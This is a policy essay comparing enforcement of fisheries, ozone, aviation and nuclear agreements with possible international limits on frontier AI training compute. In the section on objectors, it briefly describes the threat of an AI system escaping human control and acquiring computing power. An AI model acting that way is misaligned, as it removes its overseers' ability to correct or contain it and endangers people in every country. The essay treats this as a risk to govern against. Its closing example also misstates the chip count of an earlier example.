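The rules on bluefin tuna in the eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean show how an international measure becomes binding on fishing vessels. In 2018 ICCAT replaced its emergency recovery plan for the stock with a long-term management plan, which it replaced in 2019 with an amended version, Recommendation 19-04. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2053 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) put the 2019 version into EU law. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, so national parliaments did not have to pass it again.

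The EU took almost four years to do this, and ICCAT kept changing the plan in the meantime.

| Year | ICCAT | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adopts the management plan (18-02) | A 2016 regulation still carries out the old recovery plan |
| 2019 | Replaces it with 19-04 | The Commission proposes a new regulation |
| 2021 | Adopts a later version (21-08) | Parliament confirms its position |
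| 2022 | Amends the plan again (22-08) | Negotiations continue |
| 2023 | Corrects the 2022 version (23-06) | The regulation based on 19-04 enters into force |

According to European Sources Online, the Parliament and the Council, which both had to approve the text, reached an informal agreement only in March 2023. EurLexa, a database of EU law, gives 17 October 2023 as the date of entry into force. By then, ICCAT had adopted at least two newer versions of its rules, and ICCAT (2023) was amending the latest one because it contained "ambiguities and errors".

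On ICCAT's usual six-month timetable, the 2019 version bound the EU from about the middle of 2020, more than three years before the new regulation took effect. The delay does not prove that European ships broke ICCAT's rules. The 2016 regulation remained in force, other EU laws covered licences and satellite tracking, and separate acts set the quotas. But inspectors could not enforce any new ICCAT rule that these laws did not cover until the new regulation took effect.

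To prevent another delay this long, the drafters let the European Commission, the EU's executive, change fishing seasons, size limits, reporting deadlines and technical annexes by itself when ICCAT changes its rules. The Parliament and the Council can stop such a change by objecting within a set period, so the EU uses a form of tacit acceptance internally. The Commission made one set of changes this way in March 2024, five months after the regulation took effect.

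Suppose the ship is a 35-metre purse seiner registered in Spain. Before the season, the Spanish government must give an individual quota to every authorised bluefin vessel over 24 metres, including this one. It must also keep the size of the fleet in line with the national quota. By 31 January the government sends the Commission its annual plans for fishing, fleet capacity, inspection and tuna farming. The Commission combines them with other countries' plans and sends the result to ICCAT by 15 February for approval. Before the main season begins, ICCAT can therefore examine how the EU intends to enforce the limit.

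The ship may fish from 26 May to 1 July. It may not keep tuna that weigh less than 30 kilograms or measure less than 115 centimetres, apart from a 5 per cent allowance for somewhat smaller fish caught by accident. Its crew may not use aircraft or drones to find the shoals. Under the EU's general control rules, the ship also needs a fishing licence and a satellite transmitter that reports its position. If bad weather keeps the ship from fishing, Spain can extend the ship's season by up to ten days, but only if weather reports and satellite positions prove the lost time.

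Counting the catch is difficult because purse seiners usually transfer bluefin alive into towed cages, which take them to farms for fattening, so nobody can weigh them. Farms use stereoscopic cameras, which have two or more lenses, to measure the length of the fish and estimate their weight. An observer from ICCAT's regional programme sails on each purse seiner, and the authorities can refuse a transfer or order the release of fish.

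When the ship has used up its quota, it must go straight to a designated port. If it catches too much or fishes out of season, national authorities investigate and impose the penalty. If Spain as a whole exceeds its quota and cannot cover the excess by exchanging quota with another member state, the EU reduces Spain's later quotas. Member states also report their catches to the Commission, which passes the information to ICCAT.

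### The duty to make proper efforts

Articles 18 and 19 of the Fish Stocks Agreement set out the general duties behind these rules. Under Article 18, a flag state may let a ship fish on the high seas only if the state can effectively control it. The state must license the ship, keep a national record of authorised vessels, and require reports of positions and catches. It must also verify catches, for example through observers, inspections and checks on landings.

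Article 19 requires a flag state to enforce an RFMO's measures wherever violations occur, investigate alleged violations immediately, and report the outcome to the RFMO and the state that made the allegation. If there is enough evidence, the flag state must refer the case to its authorities for prosecution. A ship that has committed a serious violation may not fish on the high seas again until it has complied with any outstanding penalty.

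Penalties must be severe enough to discourage violations and deprive offenders of their profits. Suppose a skipper can take illegal tuna worth €100,000 and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, and the authorities confiscate the fish if they catch him. His expected gain is 0.8 × €100,000, or €80,000. A fine of €400,000 would cancel that gain, since 0.2 × €400,000 is also €80,000. If better inspection raised the chance of detection to one in two, a fine of €100,000 would do the same. A government with few inspectors therefore needs much harsher penalties, which its courts may be unwilling to impose.

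These duties do not settle whether a state breaks the law every time one of its ships does. In April 2015, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) answered a closely related question from the Sub-Regional Fisheries Commission, a group of West African states, about foreign ships fishing illegally in their exclusive economic zones. ITLOS (2015) advised that the flag state has an obligation of conduct and not of result. It must "deploy adequate means" and do its utmost to prevent illegal fishing, but it does not have to guarantee that every ship will obey.

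Lawyers call this standard "due diligence". For example, suppose that two states each have a trawler that exceeded its quota. The first state had tracked the ship, inspected its landings and prosecuted the owner, so it has probably met its duty. The second is in breach, even though the two violations were the same, because it had copied the quota into its law but employed no inspectors and ignored reports from other countries. As ITLOS explained, a state can choose laws that suit its own legal system, but these must include ways to monitor and secure compliance.

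The tribunal's press release, *Tribunal Delivers Its Advisory Opinion Regarding Illegal, Unreported and Unregulated Fishing Activities* (ITLOS, 2015), reports an 18 to 2 finding that a ship's violation does not by itself make the flag state liable. The state is liable if it failed to exercise due diligence. If the EU made the fishing agreement for its member states, the EU is liable instead of them, because they have transferred their authority over fisheries to it.

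The opinion is advisory and covers only the West African states' own zones. Its reasoning should still apply fairly well to the high seas, because the judges took the meaning of a duty "to ensure" from a 2011 opinion on seabed mining, and Article 19 also requires a state to "ensure compliance" by its ships.

A duty to achieve a result is easier to check than a duty of conduct. Other members can compare a national catch with a quota without knowing how many inspectors the state employs. The EU's quota deductions work this way, so a government that took every reasonable precaution can still have its quota cut the next year if its fleet overfishes. A duty of conduct is fairer to a state whose companies deceive it, but other members need evidence about its budgets, inspections and prosecutions to judge whether it tried hard enough, and the state holds most of that evidence.

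The due diligence standard is also vague. The 2011 opinion accepted that it is hard to define precisely, and added that it can change with new knowledge and must be stricter for riskier activities. ITLOS applied this idea to greenhouse gases in 2024 and, according to IISD's *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations Under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change*, called the standard "stringent" because the harm to the sea could be serious and irreversible. The law firm Fietta's *ITLOS delivers unanimous advisory opinion on obligations of UNCLOS Parties* notes that states must set up a national system that includes legislation, but that their capabilities also matter. This gives poor states some leeway, which is reasonable, but a ship owner can exploit it by registering in a country with a weak administration.

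### When a national court will not enforce the rule

A state can be bound internationally by a rule that its own courts will not apply. The best-known American example concerns methyl bromide, a soil pesticide that damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adjusted the treaty to require developed countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except for uses the parties agreed were critical.

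The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes for sixteen uses. The parties deadlocked in November 2003 and called an extraordinary meeting for the following March, where they approved 8,942 tonnes. American companies could produce or import 7,659 tonnes of this, and the remaining 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. An earlier decision of the parties allowed new production only if stocks were insufficient and users had taken all feasible steps to reduce their needs.

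The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes. It did not reduce the figure to reflect American stocks, and it let other users draw on those stocks, which appear to have been at least as large as the whole exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new production would lead to more than 10 deaths and more than 2,000 cases of non-fatal skin cancer.

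The court first dismissed the case because it considered the risk to NRDC's members trivial. It changed its mind after EPA's expert explained that lifetime risk was the better measure. EPA estimated that the rule would give one person in 129,000 a non-fatal skin cancer, while an industry group that had joined the case on EPA's side estimated one in 200,000. NRDC had nearly half a million members, so even on these estimates two to four of them would be expected to develop skin cancer because of the rule.

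NRDC then lost on the main question, when the D.C. Circuit held in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006) that the parties' decisions were not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that federal courts could not enforce them. Under the act, EPA was to grant exemptions consistent with the Montreal Protocol, but the judges did not regard the parties' later decisions about the details as part of the protocol. They reasoned that the parties had made an "agreement to agree" and that the later decisions filled gaps in the treaty instead of interpreting its words.

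The judges also worried that treating the decisions as law might be unconstitutional, because Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. They compared the case to a treaty on saving fuel whose members later agreed to a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, and thought nobody would call that limit American law. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a commentary on an international law blog, noted how much attention this argument had attracted. The D.C. Circuit chose an interpretation that let it avoid deciding whether such delegation is unconstitutional. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited".

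The ruling also leaves room for the adjustments that tighten the ozone controls, because Congress had defined the protocol to include adjustments and both sides agreed that the decisions on methyl bromide were not adjustments. A legislature can thus accept future changes to a schedule in advance, or refuse to. When Congress wrote the American phase-out of methyl bromide into law, it told EPA to be no stricter than the protocol's schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. A later tightening would bind the United States internationally, but EPA could not use that provision to impose it domestically.

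The court described the decisions as political commitments, which countries enforce by negotiating with each other. As evidence, it noted that when the parties met again after EPA issued its rule, they neither criticised the United States nor started the protocol's non-compliance procedure. Their silence is weak evidence of what they thought the law was, because they may have considered the breach minor or not wanted to confront a country whose cooperation they needed.

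A statute can solve much of this problem by ordering an agency to turn international measures into domestic regulations, as the Atlantic Tunas Convention Act does for ICCAT's rules in the United States. Fishing companies then have to obey an American regulation, made under powers from Congress, and can challenge it in an American court. This answers most of the concern about delegation because Congress can repeal those powers. But the agency can also delay or soften the rule, and the methyl bromide case suggests that outsiders may be unable to stop it from doing so.

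### Reviews, audits and inspections

Other members have several ways to find out whether a state is doing its part, and their first source is usually the state itself. For example, an Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission resolution that lets the director close a fishery also requires members to report to him. According to FAO, within ten days of a closure taking effect, they must send him the laws and administrative rules that carry it out. These documents show that a rule exists, but not that anyone enforces it.

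An RFMO's compliance committee then compares such reports with the measures in force. The reviewers are mostly government delegates, who know that their own countries will be reviewed too. Pew Charitable Trusts says the organisations often lack strong systems for identifying the ships, ports and governments that break the rules, and recommends more independent observation and tracking. It also recommends a more open review process, since most RFMOs admit journalists to their meetings only for ceremonial remarks.

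An objection also changes what a compliance committee can examine, because an objector does not violate the measure by ignoring it. Suppose 10 of 30 members object to a catch limit and 18 of the other 20 obey it. The compliance rate among the members bound by it is 90 per cent, but only 60 per cent of all members apply the limit. If nobody could object and 22 of the 30 obeyed, the compliance rate would fall to 73 per cent even though four more countries applied the limit.

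ICAO goes further in aviation by sending auditors to national authorities. The auditors ask a long list of standard questions on topics such as legislation, inspector training and the handling of safety problems. ICAO publishes each country's share of satisfactory answers as a score for "effective implementation". In the early 2020s the world average was a little under 70 per cent, and countries' scores ranged from very low to almost 100 per cent. If the auditors find an immediate danger that a government has failed to correct, ICAO can publish a "significant safety concern" about that country.

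The audit score mainly measures whether a state has a working system of oversight, so it resembles a test of due diligence. A score of 70 per cent does not necessarily mean that a country breaks 30 per cent of the standards, or that its airlines are less safe than those of a country with 75 per cent. Some scores are also based on old visits, because countries do not receive a full audit every year. Even so, RFMOs have no equally detailed and public comparison of how well their members supervise their fleets.

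Article 21 of the Fish Stocks Agreement lets one party's inspectors board another party's fishing vessels in a high seas area managed by a regional fisheries management organisation. If the inspectors find clear grounds to suspect a violation, they notify the flag state, which has three working days to reply. The flag state can either investigate the suspected violation or authorise the inspecting state to do so. If it does neither and the suspected violation is serious, for example fishing without a quota, the inspectors can stay on board and may take the vessel to port. The flag state can still take over the case at any time.

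Inspecting a ship in port raises fewer sovereignty problems because the ship has voluntarily entered another state's territory. Article 23 lets the port state examine the ship's documents, fishing gear and catch, and refuse the landing if the fish were caught in a way that undermined an RFMO's measures. The EU's bluefin regulation accordingly covers foreign vessels that arrive in European ports with bluefin on board. The Port State Measures Agreement, in force since 2016, made port controls mandatory for its parties, which must refuse entry to a ship if they have sufficient proof that it fished illegally.

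RFMOs also list ships that repeatedly fish illegally and bar them from their fisheries. A listed ship has difficulty finding a port or a buyer, even if its own government does nothing. Owners can try to evade the list by changing the ship's name and flag. Permanent identification numbers make this harder, but a ship can still sell its catch if even one port does not check them.

### Pressure through trade

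An international body can use trade restrictions against states that are unwilling to control their ships and states that never joined. ICCAT, an early user of them, recommended in 1996 that its members stop importing Atlantic bluefin from Belize, Honduras and Panama, whose ships were fishing for it outside ICCAT's rules. Three years later it applied a similar ban to one of its own members, Equatorial Guinea. Panama joined in 1998, and ICCAT soon lifted the ban on its fish. Belize and Honduras joined in the following decade.

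ICCAT later added a document that follows each bluefin catch from ship to market. Under the European Union's regulation, for example, a vessel that catches bluefin while fishing for other species can sell them only with an electronic catch document. This puts some of the burden of proof on the seller. A customs officer who cannot know what happened at sea can still reject a shipment that has no papers, although forged or inaccurate papers remain a risk.

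The EU also judges how well other countries control their fishing fleets. Under a law in force since 2010, the Commission can give a government a formal warning, known as a yellow card. If the government does not improve, the EU can issue a red card, which bans imports of fish caught by that country's vessels. The EU imposed the first bans in March 2014, on Belize, Cambodia and Guinea, and lifted Belize's that December after reforms. Thailand received a warning in April 2015 and rewrote much of its fisheries law, and the EU removed the warning in January 2019.

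These cases suggest that the threat of losing a large market can change national laws quickly. The threat should work best on countries that sell a lot of fish to Europe and have little power to retaliate. China, which has the largest distant-water fleet, received no warning in the scheme's first ten years. It is easier to verify that a country has changed its laws than that its fleet has changed how it fishes, so the lifting of a warning is mainly evidence that the Commission was satisfied.

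The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to put pressure on all states outside the treaty. From 1990 its parties had to ban imports of CFCs from these states, and they later banned exports to them. The ban was also extended to products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A state outside the treaty could avoid the restrictions if it proved to the parties that it met the same controls.

The trade ban became stronger as more countries joined the treaty. If members make up only a tenth of the world market, an outsider can trade with the other nine tenths. Once nearly all producers and buyers are in member countries, staying out means losing almost every supplier and customer. The ban also kept companies from moving production to a country without controls and exporting from there. Developing countries had another reason to join, because a fund paid for replacement technology, so the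 effect of the trade ban alone cannot be judged from the growth in membership.

### What happened to fish stocks and the ozone layer

The results in fisheries are mixed. In 2010, Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly scored 18 RFMOs on how well their rules on paper matched a list of good practices, and on the state of the fish they managed. The average score was 57 per cent for the rules and 49 per cent for the state of the fish. About two thirds of the stocks they assessed were overexploited or depleted. But the comparison covers a single period, and many RFMOs took charge of stocks that were already in trouble, which partly explains the low scores.

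Bluefin tuna recovered. ICCAT's scientists estimated that fleets caught about 61,000 tonnes from the eastern stock in 2007, more than twice the limit of 29,500. ICCAT then lowered the limit to 12,900 tonnes by 2011, shortened the seasons and tightened controls. In 2018 the scientists considered the fishing pressure sustainable and advised that the stock no longer seemed to need an emergency plan. They were less certain about the stock's size, which was above their target if they assumed that low or medium numbers of young fish were joining it, and below the target if they assumed high numbers.

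Between the overfishing of 2007 and the recovery, the catch limit, the inspections and the catch documents changed while the voting rule stayed the same. This suggests that enforcement and the level of the catch limit mattered a great deal. But the changes came close together, and there is no similar stock without them for comparison. Years with many young tuna may also have helped the stock recover.

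The ozone results are much stronger. The UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022 reported that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the controlled substances. It projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. In a 2009 modelling study, Newman and colleagues simulated a world in which production of these substances had kept growing by 3 per cent a year, and found that about two thirds of the world's ozone would be gone by 2065.

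That model shows what the chemicals would have done, but it may assume too much growth for a world without the treaty, because some countries and companies were already giving up CFCs. The economists Murdoch and Sandler argued in 1997 that the early cuts looked much like those governments would have made voluntarily. Their argument is weaker for the later phase-outs, which included many poorer countries and chemicals that were harder to replace.

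Even under this treaty, independent measurement revealed a breach that did not appear in national reports. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues found from air samples that emissions of CFC-11 had risen since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. In 2019 other scientists traced a large part of the increase to eastern China, although China had already banned the chemical. Chinese authorities took action against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

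The methyl bromide case shows why legal enforceability and actual compliance need to be measured separately. By 2006, according to the D.C. Circuit, the United States had cut its use to less than 39 per cent of the 1991 level. EPA stayed within the total tonnage that the parties had approved, even though no American court would have enforced that limit. Its dispute with NRDC was about stocks and whether users could have managed with less.

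None of this evidence isolates the effect of voting or objection rules. There are fewer than twenty RFMOs, and they differ in their fish, members, budgets and histories as well as their voting rules. The ozone treaty combines a binding majority vote with trade bans, financial aid and available substitutes, and its parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus. Comparing members that objected to a measure with members that accepted it does not solve the problem either, since the objectors are usually the members with the most to lose from complying.

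A better study would follow the same fleets before and after an RFMO changed its voting or objection rule, and compare them with fleets under an RFMO that kept its rules. It would need independent catch data, because a new rule might change what governments report as well as what their ships catch. Such changes are rare, and members often agree on them together with stricter inspection, so even this comparison might not be able to separate the effects of the two.

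## Where frontier AI differs from fishing

### National territory instead of the high seas

On the high seas, a government depends on other governments to respect the same fishing limits. The Fish Stocks Agreement uses this dependence by allowing only states that cooperate to fish regulated stocks. A government can already license, inspect or close data centres on its own territory, and it needs nobody else's permission to let a company train a model there.

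Nearly all the activity an AI body would regulate would take place inside its members' own territory. This is the equivalent of national waters, where fisheries commissions are weakest. The South Pacific commission's jack mackerel quotas, for example, did not apply in Peru's waters without Peru's agreement, although the fish there belonged to the same stock.

The law does not rule this out. The Montreal Protocol limits what factories produce on national territory, and its parties accepted that in advance. But consent is politically harder for a government when the rule falls on large companies at home, and harder still when those companies supply its armed forces. The Chicago Convention covers only civil aircraft and MARPOL exempts warships, but these exclusions do little to weaken either treaty. A military exemption could defeat an AI limit, because the same chips can train a commercial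 or a military model, and a government could move a training run into a defence programme.

For frontier AI, the closest equivalent to access to fish stocks is access to chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) gives the global hardware supply chain as one reason why checking compliance would need international cooperation. States that make advanced chips, or the machines for producing them, could refuse to sell to countries that do not accept the rules. However, this would put pressure mainly on importers, while a frontier limit matters most for the states that control the supply. Chips that a country has already bought would also keep working after a sales ban, whereas a fleet that loses access to a stock has to stop fishing it.

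### Who profits from restraint

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, class ocean fish stocks as a common good because it is hard to keep anyone out and a fish that one fleet catches is no longer there for the others. A catch limit preserves the stock for the same fleets it restrains. If it works, they can catch more fish a few years later, and the next survey will show the recovery.

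Protection from dangerous AI is closer to a public good. Every country would enjoy it, including those that did nothing, and one country's safety would not reduce another's. A developer that cancels a training run gives up a product but receives only a small share of the worldwide benefit. The benefit is also hard to demonstrate, because no one can measure a disaster that did not happen.

Competition between states makes restraint harder still. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reduces the decision to break an AI agreement to a comparison of the better chance of winning the race with the higher risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both sides. If racing while a rival holds back raised a state's chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the risk of catastrophe by 15, the state would expect to gain by racing unless it thought a catastrophe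 would be more than twice as bad as winning would be good (0.30 / 0.15 = 2). If winning were worth 30 per cent less, that threshold would fall to 1.4 times the original value of winning.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice more fully. Two states decide whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds people at virtually all economically relevant tasks. Racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The temptation to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. When one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the laggard races to overtake it despite the risk, so the state that refuses a limit may be the laggard. In some conditions, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, and a binding rule with inspections could then help a great deal. Where both fear losing the race more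 than they fear a catastrophe, an outvoted state would object or leave under any voting rule.

The model comes from a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its results depend on how bad governments believe a catastrophe would be, which nobody can measure. But it does illustrate a difference from fishing. In Maggi and Morelli's account of voting, an outvoted member complies because it expects to gain from later rounds of cooperation. Fishing nations meet every year, whereas a state that expects one victory to settle the competition has little reason to care about later rounds.

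### One objector among ten

The damage an objection does depends on how the members' efforts combine. The economist Scott Barrett sets out the possibilities in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). In an additive problem, only the total matters. Suppose ten fleets agree to cut their catches by 100 tonnes each. If one objects and keeps its catch the same, the total cut is 900 tonnes instead of 1,000, and the measure keeps 90 per cent of its effect.

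In a weakest-link problem, the least effective participant determines the result for everyone. Barrett's example is smallpox. International assistance of about $100 million helped to eradicate it, which saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year. If one country had failed to eliminate the disease, every country would have had to keep vaccinating, and nearly all of that saving would have been lost.

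Weakest-link problems give states a stronger reason to cooperate, since each knows that its own failure would ruin the result. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding in weakest-link games, as theory predicts. But a government will behave like the players in those games only if it believes the danger is real, and governments disagree about whether the danger from AI is real.

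Harm from AI misuse, including fraud, cyberattacks and accidents, probably grows roughly in proportion to the number of systems with poor safeguards, so a limit that most states apply prevents most of it. Loss of control looks more like a weakest-link problem, because a single system that escaped human control might endanger every country, including those whose own developers had been careful. The table compares the two risks for ten states of equal size, assuming that states applying the limit create no risk and that failures in different states are independent.

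| States that object | Misuse prevented | Chance of losing control, if each objector has a 10% chance | Chance of losing control, if each objector has a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 0% | 65% | Over 99.9% |

If unrestrained development in any one state has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, compliance by nine of ten states still reduces the danger from 65 per cent to 10. If that chance is 90 per cent, their compliance achieves almost nothing. A single objector therefore defeats the measure only if one unrestrained developer is very likely to cause the disaster. People who think the danger is moderate have better reason to accept a rule with a few objectors than people who think disaster is nearly certain.

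The division between misuse and loss of control is not sharp either. Even loss of control could be partly additive, because an escaped system might do damage in proportion to the computing power it could obtain, and other countries might contain it. Misuse can become a weakest-link problem when a developer releases an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards, and running it takes far less computing power than training it did. One state that permits such releases can undo the restrictions of all the others. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied, whereas a fisheries commission that sets a quota too high can lower it the following year.

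Fishing also has a weakest-link problem in the reflagging of ships, which Barrett's later classification, reproduced in AI Impacts (2016), lists as one. Ships can escape every other state's rules by registering in a single permissive state.

A more hopeful possibility is that the best effort decides the outcome. AI Impacts puts the technical problem of making advanced AI safe in this category. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that if one state learned to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions and shared the method, others would probably adopt it. An objector would then matter much less. However, Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety techniques also make systems more capable, so the state that discovers them may prefer to keep them secret. A safe method would also not stop a state from cutting corners to win a race, and AI Impacts treats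 avoiding such a race as a separate problem of mutual restraint.

### Tonnes, chips and operations

The weight of a tuna catch directly measures what a fleet has taken from the stock, and inspectors can weigh the catch once it is landed. Training compute measures an AI model's danger less directly, and the computing operations leave nothing physical for inspectors to measure afterwards.

Inspectors can count chips more easily than operations, but a chip count gives only a rough estimate of the computation used in training. Suppose an inspector finds 40,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, that a company used for one 100-day training run. The run would total 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips averaged 20 per cent of full speed, and 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP if they averaged 60 per cent. If the legal threshold were 10^26 FLOP, the inspector could not tell from the number of chips whether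 the company had crossed it. The chips might also have spent part of the time answering customers' requests. Inspectors would need the company's logs or monitoring built into the hardware to find out.

The logs contain trade secrets and possibly military ones. Fishing companies hide catches too, but inspecting a ship's hold does not reveal valuable technology. An inspector at an AI company might learn things that a rival state would pay a great deal for. The hardware paper also raises the worry that states could suddenly abandon an agreement that relies on verification. A state with its data centres intact could resume training quickly, perhaps before the others had agreed on a response.

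The correct threshold also changes over time. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes a possible international reference band of about 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, combined with a capability test and reviewed as algorithms improve. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given capability each year, a model that required 10^26 FLOP at the start would need only 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. It would then fall well below the band but be just as dangerous. Fish stocks change too, but a tonne of catch always removes the same amount of fish.

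### Few states and fast growth

Frontier AI depends on far fewer countries than most fisheries do. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) identified AI-oriented data centres with a capacity of 13.8 gigawatts in 2024, 67 per cent of it in the United States. It projects that in 2030 the United States will have 35.3 gigawatts, or 73 per cent of the total, China 2.5 and the United Kingdom 1.4. The ten largest national markets would together have 93 per cent. These figures measure electrical capacity, not training compute. They cover only sites the researchers could identify, so they may understate capacity in countries that disclose little, and China's low figure needs particular caution.

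Ownership of AI chips is concentrated too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that a single AI company may hold 10 to 40 per cent of the world's data-centre AI chips at any one time.

This creates a problem for majority voting. Imagine a body of 30 members that includes the ten countries with the most capacity. On the 2030 projection, the other 20 would have two thirds of the votes but at most 7 per cent of the world's capacity between them. They could adopt a strict limit that would barely affect them. If the United States then objected, the limit would cover only 27 per cent of capacity. If ten states had equal capacity and one objected, the limit would still cover 90 per cent.

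Having few important states also has advantages. Barrett argues that public goods are easier to supply when fewer countries share them, because a threat to stop cooperating is more credible. Blomquist and colleagues add that a powerful state may gain enough from a public good to provide it alone. A government with most of the world's AI capacity could make a large difference by limiting its own companies, but it would have to believe its rivals would not overtake it in the meantime.

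Training compute is growing fast enough to be a problem for every procedure in the earlier treaties. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, existing trends imply that it will increase 10,000-fold between GPT-4, the leading language model of 2023, and 2030, or about 3.7-fold a year. The largest training runs would roughly double in size during ICCAT's six-month objection window. They would grow about elevenfold during the 22 months that a MARPOL amendment takes, at minimum, to go from circulation to entry into force. The trend may not last, since the report describes future investment as uncertain, but an annex with a fixed number would need either much shorter deadlines or a formula that adjusts the number automatically.

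Expert advice would also have to come faster. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, note that the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years to produce each assessment, and argue that an AI report produced this way would be outdated by the time it was published. They suggest dividing the work among several panels, as the ozone treaty does, and adding a service that warns governments of new dangers in real time. Faster assessment leaves less time for review, but a government facing a costly limit will want to check the evidence behind it.

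### Fisheries, aviation, ozone or nuclear safeguards

Fisheries commissions offer the best example of a numerical limit that members revise regularly on scientific advice and that can survive some objections. Their weakness as a model for AI is that the restrained fleets expect to profit when the stock recovers and need access to waters they do not control.

Aviation fits national sovereignty better, because ICAO audits governments and leaves them to supervise their own airlines. States could refuse AI services from countries without adequate oversight, just as they can refuse to recognise aircraft certificates issued under weaker standards. For Klein and Patrick, common standards have the further advantage of discouraging companies from moving to the most lenient jurisdiction. But they point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies dominate it, and that rivalry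 among the major powers makes a near-universal treaty difficult. Barrett treats much of aviation as a coordination problem, in which each country wants to follow the same rule as the others. A pilot gains nothing from using a language that air traffic control does not understand. Compute limits are different, because a state could gain a lot by exceeding a limit that its rivals respect.

The ozone treaty comes closer to AI regulation, since it restricts domestic industry to prevent harm that crosses borders and gives outvoted members no opt-out when the controls tighten. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* attributes its success partly to strong scientific consensus, a danger that the public could easily understand, and benefits large enough to justify some states acting even alone. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's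 work, stresses that substitutes for CFCs were also relatively cheap. Smaller AI models can replace frontier models for many commercial tasks, but a government that wants the most capable system in the world will not regard a weaker one as a substitute.

Nuclear safeguards are the closest parallel to the security problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. A state declares how much material it has at each facility, and the agency compares the declaration with its own measurements and other information. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for an AI equivalent of each of 24 IAEA tools.

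The counterpart of a nuclear inventory would be a confidential list of the hardware in each data centre. If a site began the year with 50,000 chips, received 10,000 and shipped out 4,000, it should have 56,000 at the end. A count of 55,200 would leave 800 chips unaccounted for. Krawec considers this approach sound in principle but rates its short-term feasibility as low, because a central body would need the power to demand the information. A public database of company announcements, research papers and chip shipments scored high on feasibility, since independent researchers could build it without anyone's consent, but deception would be much easier.

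Even a perfect inventory would show only where the chips are. Nuclear inspectors can measure whether uranium is close to weapons grade, but a chip looks the same whether it has trained a forbidden model or a permitted one. The IAEA also cannot punish a violation. It reports to the UN Security Council and member states, which decide what to do (Wasil 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*). In Iran's case, this led to sanctions and a negotiated agreement, which the United States substantially weakened by withdrawing in 2018. When the related body for chemical weapons found Syria in violation, Russia's position on the Security Council prevented stronger measures. The United States, China and Russia all have a veto there, so the same arrangement for AI would be least effective against some of the states it most needed to restrain.

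Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, nevertheless regard non-proliferation combined with norms of use as the only multilateral approach with a strong precedent for powerful military technologies. Non-proliferation mainly stops more states from acquiring a technology, but a limit on frontier AI would have to restrain the states that already lead. Emery-Xu et al. found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They also consider an international monopoly, in which a single joint project would develop the technology. This would need less intrusive monitoring but could require states to give up more sovereignty.

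The objection that none of these models fits is therefore fairly strong. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) says that AI could cause a catastrophe, as nuclear and biological weapons could, and that limiting it would mean giving up economic benefits, as environmental regulation typically does. Klein and Patrick expect several overlapping institutions instead of a single agency. The objection is stronger against copying a whole organisation than against borrowing particular procedures. For example, states could combine an ozone-style vote on technical limits with nuclear-style inventories of chips. But that combination would still depend on the leading AI states accepting the limits, and its only precedent for binding such states without an opt-out comes from chemicals they could replace fairly cheaply.

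## AI bodies and laws that already exist

No international body can yet impose a binding limit on training compute. The closest working example is the European Union's AI Act, which attaches legal duties to a compute threshold and lets the European Commission change that threshold without a new law. The EU could pass the Act because its 27 member states had already given it the power to legislate for them. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China launched in 2026, has a wider potential membership but much weaker powers.

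### The European compute threshold

Article 51 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It singles out those with "systemic risk", broadly models that match the capabilities of the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The training run in the earlier example, which used ten thousand chips for 100 days and came to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, would pass this threshold after 29 days.

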